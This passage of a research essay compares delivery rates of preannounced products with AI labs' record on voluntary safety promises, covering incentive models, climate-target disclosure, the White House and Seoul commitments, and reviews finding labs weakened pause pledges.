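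Firms with a large share of the market for the previous disk size were more punctual, as were firms that sold many other drives or had come from a related industry. This fits Choi and colleagues' argument that a firm is more careful with its promises when it has more future sales to protect. Bayus and colleagues similarly found that long delays were less common at larger firms. But large firms may also be more punctual because they can usually assign more engineers to a project that is falling behind. Large disk-drive firms tended to set later dates, but they were more likely to meet their dates even after Berchicci and colleagues allowed for this.

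Firms that scheduled an earlier entry than their rivals were more likely to be late. Either bluffing or ordinary overoptimism could produce this pattern. Firms were also late more often when their technology was near the frontier or when they were attempting a large technical jump. That agrees with what managers told Wu and colleagues about innovative products.

The two studies seem to disagree about cannibalization, in which a firm's new product takes sales from its old ones. Both sets of researchers expected firms facing this threat to be more punctual, to avoid the kind of sales collapse that ruined Osborne. In the managers' survey, however, the threat was associated with longer delays. Wu and colleagues suggest that, as the launch approaches, a profitable existing product starts to look safer than an untested replacement. They cite IBM, which developed a faster type of processor but held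 it back and lost ground to competitors. Mitchell (2023), in *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays*, also notes that firms sometimes delay a product on purpose to protect existing ones.

Berchicci and colleagues found the opposite, but they assumed that firms with a large share of the old market had more sales to lose, rather than measuring cannibalization directly. Wu and colleagues asked managers about the expected loss of sales and treated market dominance as a separate factor, which was associated with shorter delays. The disk-drive result may therefore reflect dominance more than cannibalization, so both findings could be right.

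### Crowdfunded products

On Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, people pay for a product before its creator has made it, and the creator gives an estimated delivery date. Mollick (2014), in *Dynamics of Crowdfunding*, notes that creators had no clear legal obligation to deliver. Since they were paid up front and faced little formal penalty for failing to deliver, we might expect false announcements to be common.

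Mollick identified 381 design and technology projects that had promised delivery before July 2012 and had clear outcomes. Only 25% delivered on time, and 33% still hadn't delivered when the study ended. The late projects were 2.4 months late on average, but this figure would have grown as the outstanding ones arrived. Only 14 projects (3.6%) had issued refunds or stopped answering their backers, so most creators seem to have meant to deliver but misjudged how long it would take.

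Popular projects took longer to deliver. At any given time, a project that had raised ten times its goal was half as likely to deliver as one that had just met its goal. The creators of the 50 best-funded projects of 2012 told CNNMoney that delays came from manufacturing problems, shipping, design changes and unexpected certification requirements. Creators would be unlikely to admit that they had named a false date to attract money, so these interviews can't rule that out. The link with overfunding makes their account more believable, since a creator who expected 200 orders and received 2,000 faces a different manufacturing task.

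Later studies give a better estimate of how many projects never deliver. Mollick surveyed 47,188 backers for *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter* and estimated that about 9% of funded projects never deliver, with a possible range of 5% to 14%. In a student thesis, *From the Crowd to the Market* (2019), Dzene examined almost a thousand American technology projects and found that 92% delivered, with an average delay of 80 days. None of these samples include Kickstarter projects that missed their funding goal or products that their creators abandoned before asking for money.

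In the backers' survey, 65% agreed that their reward had come on time and 17% disagreed, according to the trade site ICv2. That is hard to reconcile with the 25% on-time rate in Mollick's earlier study. The type of project doesn't explain the gap, since Mollick also checked 200 projects in categories such as film and food and found that 23% were on time. Creators may have improved by 2015, and the survey's low response rate, about one in ten, may have skewed the result. But many backers were probably judging whether the wait felt reasonable, without looking up the date.

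### How investors react to a delay

Stock prices give some idea of what lateness costs. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) examined 101 firms that publicly announced that a product would miss its promised date. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, the firms lost an average of 5.25% of their market value around the day of the announcement. The average loss was $119.3 million in 1991 dollars.

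The 5.25% loss is large, but not all of it is a penalty for a false announcement. A late product earns its first revenue later and may lose customers to competitors, so investors would value the firm less even if it had never named a date. Because the figure combines these delayed and lost sales with any damage to the firm's credibility, it can't be used to estimate β, the penalty parameter in the Bayus model. The sample also includes only delays that firms announced. A firm that misses a date without announcing the delay may avoid some of the loss, at least for a while.

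Berchicci and colleagues also found that disk-drive makers that missed their dates went on to sell less in the new market than those that met them, after trying to allow for the possibility that weaker firms are both later and less successful. The firms therefore had a commercial reason to be on time, yet a third still missed their dates.

*New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value* (Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha, 2006) tracked stock returns after preannouncements and found that firms benefit most when their announcements are specific and reliable. Details matter, according to an American Marketing Association research digest by Talay, Akdeniz and Kirca, because a firm that has published specifics has less room to change its plans and would suffer more if it failed to deliver.

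In the American car industry, however, Talay and colleagues found that investors' initial stock reaction to a preannouncement generally didn't predict how well the model would sell. The reaction was informative mainly when the announcement was detailed and truthful, the model was a modest improvement, and the brand had a good reputation.

### DIVX and announcements without a date

The delivery figures cover only products with a promised date, so they leave out some of the announcements that worry competitors most. One was DIVX, a rival to DVD that the electronics retailer Circuit City announced in September 1997. Customers would buy a disc for $4 or $5, watch it for 48 hours, and pay again to watch it later. Circuit City gave no firm launch date and had nothing to demonstrate for months, so DVD enthusiasts soon called DIVX vaporware.

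Dranove and Gandal estimate that the announcement reduced sales of DVD players by about 20% between September and December 1997. The estimate is uncertain because its t-statistic in their preferred analysis is about −1.5, short of the roughly −2 that researchers usually want before ruling out chance. It also depends on what DVD sales would have been in the format's first Christmas season without DIVX. The weekly figures add some support, because sales fell through the last quarter of 1997 but rose strongly in the same quarter of 1998.

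In January 1998 Circuit City showed a DIVX prototype and gave its first timetable, with a trial in two cities that summer and a national launch in the fall. The trial began in June and the national launch followed on September 25, so DIVX was on time by the first dates Circuit City gave. Including it in a study of delays would lower the average delay, but it probably did the most harm to DVD sales before Circuit City had given any date. Circuit City dropped the format in June 1999.

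Dranove and Gandal couldn't tell whether Circuit City had announced DIVX early to slow its rival or because it believed the launch was close. In either case, DVD sales recovered once buyers learned how far away DIVX was.

### A base rate for dated announcements

The samples differ in their definitions of lateness and their treatment of undelivered products, so averaging their results would give a false sense of precision.

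| Study | Sample | Share late | Average delay | Never delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayus and colleagues | 123 software products | 47% by more than three months | 3.5 months overall | Left out |
| Wu and colleagues | 113 products described by managers | 71% | 9.3 weeks if late | Not reported |
| Berchicci and colleagues | 109 disk-drive entries | 33% by at least a month | 3.5 months overall, 10 months if late | 8 of 117 planned entries |
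| Mollick | 381 Kickstarter projects | About 75%, including those still outstanding | 2.4 months so far if late | 3.6% had clearly failed |
| Dzene | Almost 1,000 Kickstarter projects | Not reported | 80 days | 8% |

When an established technology firm announces a product with a release date, a reasonable starting estimate is a 30% to 60% chance that it will arrive on time. The lower figure comes from the managers' survey, and the upper one comes from the disk drive data after including the eight products that never shipped. For startups and first-time creators, the chance is probably near the bottom of this range or slightly below it.

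The average delay is likely to be between one and a half and three and a half months, counting on-time products as zero. Once a product has missed its date, the average delay is longer, ranging from two to ten months across these samples. The software record suggests that a product has a roughly even chance of arriving within three months of its promised date.

The chance that a preannounced product will never arrive is probably 5% to 10%, but this is the least certain of the estimates. Wu and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects in which firms canceled more than 30% before completion. Many of those were presumably unannounced internal projects, and firms may wait to announce a product until it has survived the riskiest stage. If they announce earlier, the samples above are missing many failures.

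An observer should expect an outcome nearer the pessimistic end of each range if the product depends on new technology or if the firm rushed the announcement to answer a competitor. A dominant firm deserves somewhat more confidence. The software data give no reason to allow extra months for a distant promised date, but a correlation in one sample is a weak basis for ignoring lead time altogether.

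These rates also mean that a missed date is weak evidence about a firm's honesty. Delays of two or three months are common even among firms that eventually deliver what they promised. Delays of more than a year are much less common, and the managers' survey recorded none, but even these don't prove dishonesty. SyQuest's drive was sixteen months late because of technical problems.

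## What changes when the thing announced is a safety measure?

A software firm that misses a release date usually hurts itself, because it can't sell a product it hasn't finished. A lab that skips a safety measure may benefit, because it saves engineers' time and computing power and may be able to release its next model sooner. The firms in the software and disk drive records mostly had a commercial reason to deliver, so a lab's delivery record on safety could be worse than theirs even if its staff were just as good at estimating dates.

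### Who listens to a safety promise

Haan's firm had two audiences and wanted them to believe different things. A lab that makes a safety promise has at least five.

Legislators and officials who believe the promise may decide that a law can wait. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release (NHPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). On September 29 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

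Customers who believe a lab's safety promise may choose its models over a rival's, but they have no reason to delay buying. A lab can therefore announce a safety measure years early without the collapse in sales that ruined Osborne. It also lacks an incentive that kept firms honest in Ofek and Turut's model, where a firm profited from an announcement only if it could later sell a real product to the customers who had waited.

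Employees may join the lab or stay there because of the promise, and may plan their own work around it. They are also the most likely to know whether the lab keeps it.

Investors may dislike a safety promise if they believe it. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. If so, a lab might want legislators to believe its promise and investors to doubt it, a position close to that of Haan's firm. Some investors presumably also worry about accidents and lawsuits, and would welcome a promise that made these less likely.

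Rival labs may slow down because they feel less pressure, or speed up because they see a chance to take the lead.

### Forestalling regulation

The closest parallel to deterring a competitor from entering a market is deterring a legislature from regulating an industry. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats regulation as a kind of entry. Consumers can "enter" politics by pressing for a law, but organizing a campaign is costly, and firms can deter them by restraining themselves voluntarily. An ordinary incumbent deters a rival by making entry less profitable, whereas these firms deter consumers by giving them part of what they want.

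Suppose a new law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning to pass it would cost the public 30. If the industry does nothing, the campaign is worthwhile. If firms voluntarily adopt measures worth 75, the law would add only 25, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign. The firms then avoid the last and probably most expensive quarter of what the law would have required.

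A promise might forestall a law for less than adopting the measures would. If firms promise measures worth 80 to the public, and the public thinks there is a 90% chance that they will adopt them, the promise is worth 72 and a campaign for a law still isn't worth its cost. If the public puts the chance at 50%, the promise is worth only 40 and the campaign goes ahead. Whether a promise alone forestalls a law therefore depends on whether the public believes it, just as the effect of a preannouncement in the product models depends on whether it is believed.

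Maxwell and colleagues, however, studied what firms did. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms released less toxic waste when the threat grew. Membership may also reflect local attitudes that influence firms in other ways. But if Maxwell and colleagues are right, a company may make real improvements to head off a law, so that motive alone doesn't show bad faith.

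A model of AI development reaches a similar conclusion about pledges, provided that those who break them are punished. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) describes a race in which punishing all risk-taking can lead to worse outcomes for society. In the alternative it models, developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and their peers or an institution punish those who sign and then break it. This arrangement benefits society in every version of a short race that the paper considers. The paper treats pledges as a substitute for regulation rather than a tactic for avoiding it, and its pledges carry sanctions that most labs' promises lack.

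GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union all used the labs' safety frameworks as a foundation for binding rules, so the frameworks haven't simply kept legislators away. Illinois has since passed what the law firm Mintz (2026) describes as the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models. The September accord may not stay voluntary either, since the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

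A lab could still gain if legislators copied its policy instead of writing a stricter one. But some labs may want binding rules. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. A firm may support regulation because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to cut safety spending. The wish to forestall regulation could therefore plausibly explain some promises, especially those made while a bill is pending, but is unlikely to explain all of them.

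### When does a self-interested lab keep its promise?

Suppose that a promise has fallen due and that the lab cares only about its own profits. Call the cost of delivering C, including any revenue the lab would give up. Call the chance that outsiders detect a breach q, and the loss the lab would suffer if they did L. The lab keeps its promise if

C ≤ q × L

Suppose that keeping a safety promise would cost a lab $200 million, and that a detected breach would cost it $500 million in fines, lost customers, departing staff and damaged trust. If the probability of detection, q, is 0.3, a breach costs $150 million on average, so the lab breaks the promise. If q is 0.5, the average cost rises to $250 million and the lab delivers. The two options cost the same when q is 0.4. In the Bayus model, where β scales the penalty for lateness, everyone sees the delay, so q is effectively 1.

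To detect a breach, someone has to find out what the lab did, and others have to agree that it broke its promise. If the first has a 60% chance of happening and the second then has a 50% chance, q, the chance of detecting a breach, is 0.3. Wording so clear that nobody could dispute a breach would double q to 0.6. The lab would then keep its promise without any extra inspection, so precise wording may be as valuable as an auditor.

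The same numbers can be used to work out when listeners learn something from a promise. A careful lab might be able to deliver for $120 million, perhaps because it has already done some of the work, while a careless lab would need $200 million. With q at 0.3, the careful lab would deliver, and the careless lab would break the promise and lose $150 million on average. If being believed is worth $140 million, only the careful lab makes the promise. If it is worth $180 million, the careless lab is tempted to make it too, with no intention of delivering. Raising q to 0.5 would make delivering cheaper for the careless lab than breaking the promise, but delivery would still cost $200 million, more than the $180 million gained from being believed, so the lab would again make no promise.

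A lab may have less reason to keep a safety promise when breaking it is less likely to provoke a law. Suppose $300 million of the $500 million loss from a breach is the expected cost of such a law. If legislators lose interest, L falls to $200 million, and the lab will deliver only if detection is certain. The promise itself could cause this if it leads legislators to drop a bill they would struggle to revive later.

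In the condition, audits affect q and penalties affect L. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the September accord provides for audits but sets no penalties. The audits could raise q, which might be enough to get some safety work done. But if little happens to a lab that fails an audit, L may be too small for a higher q to matter.

Real labs may also value safety for its own sake. A lab that would pay $60 million for the measure even if nobody were watching has an effective cost of $140 million, and would keep the promise even at a q of 0.3. Some of that willingness to pay comes from self-interest, since a catastrophe would ruin the lab too. But in Gan's model, each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds, so it invests less in caution than it would if the labs decided jointly.

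### Competition raises the cost of delivery

A lab decides whether to deliver when the promise falls due, and C may have changed by then. Suppose a safety measure requires $50 million of work and delays a release by a month. If a month's delay costs $50 million when the lab makes the promise, C is $100 million. With L at $500 million and q at 0.3, qL is $150 million, so the lab expects to deliver. If a month's delay costs $150 million by the due date, C has risen to $200 million and the lab would rather break its promise, even though it made the promise honestly and q has not fallen.

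A month's delay may come to cost a lab more because its revenue has grown or because competitors have caught up. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that as more firms enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety.

Gan quantifies the contest in a scenario where three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe, by about 0.083. Without the contest for first place, a reduction of 0.0075 would be enough. The race takes 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. But Gan assumed that the labs would devote half of their computing power to research and set the strength of the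 contest to produce that result, so these figures illustrate how rivalry could raise C but don't measure how much it does.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that people become less cautious as a race develops. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired players who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

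These results come from 338 people playing a game, and the researchers found them only after their planned hypotheses had failed. Neither a higher maximum risk nor a player's general attitude to risk had the predicted effect. The response to an opponent's last move was consistent across the analyses, but the effect of falling behind was less consistent. The experiment makes it somewhat more plausible that one lab's shortcut leads to another's, but it provides little evidence about how large companies make decisions.

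Anthropic has explained its retreat from a promise in these terms. According to Model Republic, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A lab facing a rising C would say this, but so could a lab that no longer wanted to keep a burdensome promise.

Conditional commitments are especially prone to this problem. A lab that promises to hold back any model with a dangerous capability will usually have to keep that promise just after building its most powerful model. Customers are likely to want that model most, so delaying it is likely to cost the lab more than delaying any earlier one.

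### Where the comparison with products weakens

When a lab announces a safety measure, no buyer is waiting to receive it. In Choi and colleagues' model, customers learn that a firm lied when they see the finished product, but a missing safety measure may leave no such evidence. If a safeguard would prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, then 99% of the time a lab that skipped it will get through the year without that accident, just as a lab that built it would. Someone therefore has to be willing to check separately whether the lab delivered.

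The lab often decides what counts as success. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that labs define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. A software firm also writes its own specifications, but customers can try the software and disagree. GovAI made a similar complaint about Anthropic's 2026 policy, under which the company sets its goals, grades its progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires independent review of the company's risk reports only in narrow circumstances. Mandatory audits like those in Illinois should reduce the problem, provided auditors can reject a lab's definition of success.

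The lab can also move a threshold. When a software firm postpones a release, anyone can compare the new date with the old one. A safety threshold is harder to track because both its wording and the tests for it can change. Anthropic's earlier policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and Anthropic promised to make a case that it had reduced such a model's risks to an acceptable level. As GovAI describes, the 2026 rewrite removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The rewrite also turned that promise into a recommendation for the whole industry.

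A lab that learns more about a risk should sometimes move a threshold, and GovAI thought several of Anthropic's changes were justified. Anthropic gave the old thresholds as a reason for the rewrite. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to do so. According to Model Republic, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says this pressure was real but doesn't believe it led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether it did, which lowers q even for a lab that behaves well.

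The last difference is that a safety measure may reduce revenue, whereas a product earns it. For a finished product, C is usually negative, because the firm makes money by delivering. A missed product date therefore suggests that the firm couldn't finish in time. A missed safety promise might mean the same, or it might mean that the lab preferred not to finish. Some safety measures pay for themselves, such as better security for corporate clients who insist on it, and labs' record of delivering these should be closer to that of ordinary products. We expect more broken promises among measures that delay a release or cause a model to refuse paying customers.

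### Climate targets that disappeared

Corporate climate targets resemble safety promises in several of these ways. Companies set them voluntarily, report their own progress and may lose money by meeting them, and few customers check the results. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines 1,041 firms whose emissions targets expired in 2020.

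| Outcome | Firms | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the firm had set it in an earlier year and never disclosed the outcome. Finnair's target for 2020 was one of these. The airline's financial statements didn't mention it when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its carbon emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

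Some firms replaced their old targets with more ambitious ones, so a target that disappeared isn't always a hidden failure. Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to work out the outcomes of the disappeared targets that were set as absolute amounts, and found that 63.2% would have been missed. If that rate held for all 320 firms whose targets disappeared, about 28% of the whole sample missed their targets, compared with 12% of the firms that disclosed an outcome.

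Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, shareholder proposals or environmental ratings, except that one agency gave lower ratings to firms that had missed unambitious targets. Announcing a target, however, had improved both media sentiment and ratings. In terms of the condition above, firms gained from promising, and q × L was close to zero on average. Most firms still reported meeting their targets, so either C was low for many of them or they had reasons to deliver that the condition leaves out.

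The media covered only 3 of the 88 failures, or 3.4%. If breaches by labs were as likely to be detected, a potential loss of $500 million would deter only breaches that saved the lab less than $17 million.

All three firms in the news had admitted missing their targets. Shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by about 5.8% and 4.2% relative to their expected returns in the days around the articles. Two cases can't show that the articles caused the falls. If they did, investors punished firms that admitted failure, while others avoided punishment by keeping quiet. In Choi and colleagues' model, admitting failure earns a firm more trust later. A lab that saw the opposite happen would learn to let its promises lapse without saying so.

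Scrutiny seems to help firms meet their emissions targets, though it may also encourage them to drop targets quietly. Firms with more media coverage of their emissions were more likely to achieve their targets and less likely to let them disappear. But more targets disappeared in countries that require environmental disclosure, possibly because dropping a target there was less damaging than visibly missing it.

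Frontier labs are few and attract far more attention than most of these firms, so the press would probably notice if one failed to publish a promised report. The climate record is a better guide to promises about internal security or computing power, which outsiders can't easily observe. Companies still make climate promises even though enforcement is weak. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025.

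### Other reasons to make a promise

Some safety promises may be sincere plans made under uncertainty, the kind Karnofsky hoped if-then commitments would encourage. Such plans will sometimes be wrong because a capability may arrive early or a safeguard may prove impossible. Revising them is then normal, as it is in a software project. This explanation is hard to test because almost any change is consistent with it. It is more believable if the lab announces its changes and makes some promises stricter, since a lab that only wanted to escape its obligations would loosen them every time.

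A promise may also push the lab itself to follow through. Even if outsiders would never notice a breach, employees would, so q is close to 1 inside the company. The loss there is smaller, mainly embarrassment and annoyed managers, but it falls on the people responsible for the work. An early promise can also lower C by getting the company to hire and budget well before the deadline.

Anthropic's first policy seems to have had some effect of this kind. Karnofsky quotes the company as saying that its security, interpretability and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have the next level of safeguards ready in time. Those safeguards are now in place and include filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft. The company is describing its own success, and it might have hired many of the same people anyway as it grew.

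A forcing function also needs a goal that people think they can reach. The old policy was less useful for its more distant goals, such as protecting models from theft by governments, which Anthropic came to regard as too costly to meet alone. An unreachable goal gives staff little to work toward and adds to the pressure to decide that the threshold hasn't been crossed. Anthropic now describes its goals with target dates as "ambitious but achievable", which should make them a fairer test of the forcing-function idea.

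Finally, a lab may make a promise to encourage its rivals to match it. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita argues that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This is nearly the reverse of entry deterrence, because the lab gains when rivals copy it. In its 2026 policy, GovAI reports, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

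Gan is less optimistic about one lab's influence. In Gan's model, when a single lab adopts the pace that would be best for all labs, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule. Under other assumptions about the prize, rivals might not slow down in response at all.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps explain when a promise could make a difference. In its model, two firms share the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, they race whatever either says. If it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The model doesn't include announcements, but in this middle range even a promise that required no sacrifice could help by changing what the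 other firm expects.

In their model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities until they deploy them. The longer the gap between building an AI system and deploying it, the bigger the lead a firm that breaks its promise can gain before its rival can respond. A lab that wants rivals to match its promise therefore has a selfish reason to let them check that it is keeping its word.

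## How many of their 2023 to 2025 promises did the labs keep?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had met their commitments by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. The study is the most systematic check of the labs' early promises, but it measures what companies disclosed, which can differ a good deal from what they did.

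### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have testers probe their models for dangers, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and safety, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

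The White House text didn't specify what would count as success, so Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own words. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to December 31, 2024 showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

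OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), Anthropic 24 and Google 23. Apple came last with four, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier labs, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies earned none of the three available points, and no company earned all three. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The company scores fit the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two points, and Google and Amazon evidently earned one each, for a total of eight out of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

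A zero on security means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the scores don't show that companies broke five-sixths of their security promises. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses to potential thieves, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Some of the sixteen also do little model development, so they may have had few weights to protect. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators in public, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

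High scores can mislead too. Labeling AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Every company earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

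Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct seemed to undermine them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

The 53% average could therefore be too low if companies kept promises without disclosing it, or too high if the scoring was generous. It also doesn't show how much the promises changed what companies did. All sixteen companies reported on their models' capabilities, but a company selling a model would do that anyway. Because the commitments had no due dates, the study can't show whether any company was late.

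### A review that found labs retreating

A newer review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), found that the leading labs had weakened some of their promises. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and this was the index's fourth edition. WBUR and NPR's program *Here & Now* covered the review in July 2026 in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

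The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of them completed. They organized it under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. Each graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

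Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both Cs. Meta earned a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did.

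These grades also cover matters such as user privacy, military work and performance on safety benchmarks, so they don't measure promise-keeping. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition that listed it among the companies in retreat. The finding about pause pledges is more relevant, and readers can check it by comparing successive versions of the labs' frameworks. But it covers only one kind of promise, so it can't show whether the labs also did worse on the others.

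Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panelists share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. The institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Relying on those reports would tend to raise the grades, though the panelists' concerns might lower them.

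When the Future of Life Institute published the index, Russell made the broader charge that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. By weakening their pledges, labs have given themselves more room to do this, but that doesn't show that they plan to.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These commitments are the best test of whether labs keep their promises on time, because the companies signed on the same day and had the same deadline. According to the UK government, which announced the commitments jointly with South Korea, each company that hadn't already published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company measures severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable,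 and how it would stay below that level.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as February 10, 2025, the day the French summit opened. Four more companies joined after the Seoul summit. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added new signatories only three days before the French summit, so they may have had little time to write anything.

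METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which companies have published a framework. Combined with the publication dates, it gives the following record.

| What the company had published | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | None |
| A framework between the two summits | Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon | Magic |
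| A draft by the deadline | xAI | None |
| A framework by March 2025 | None | Nvidia |
| Something narrower than the pledge required | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the original sixteen companies met the deadline if xAI's draft counts. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before they signed, Google DeepMind by only four days, so they were in no danger of missing it. Of the other thirteen, seven (54%) delivered on time, or six (46%) without xAI's draft. Both rates are within the 30% to 60% on-time range for products from established technology firms.

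Most late products eventually arrive, but no company that was a month late with its framework in March 2025 had published one by December. METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in March, and METR's December update to its survey of their contents listed the same twelve companies. The Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Mistral or at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in June 2026. So six of the thirteen companies (46%) had not delivered what they promised by the last count, compared with 5% to 10% for products.

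One plausible reason is that a late product still earns money when it ships, whereas companies got most of the credit for a safety framework when they promised it at the summit. Some of the companies may also have had little to write about. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. That explanation is less plausible for Mistral and Zhipu, which kept releasing advanced models.

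*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but five of the other signatories hadn't either, counting IBM and Samsung. Self-reporting makes it harder to tell whether a company has published one. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), which relied partly on companies' survey answers, listed Z.ai's framework as published. METR's list and the institute's own index from the following summer both contradict this.

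The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks that existed in 2025 were published that year. Since METR had counted all twelve by March, at least seven must have been published in the first three months. Meta published its framework a week before the summit, Microsoft two days before, and Amazon on the day. These companies might eventually have written frameworks without the pledge, but the timing is hard to explain without the deadline.

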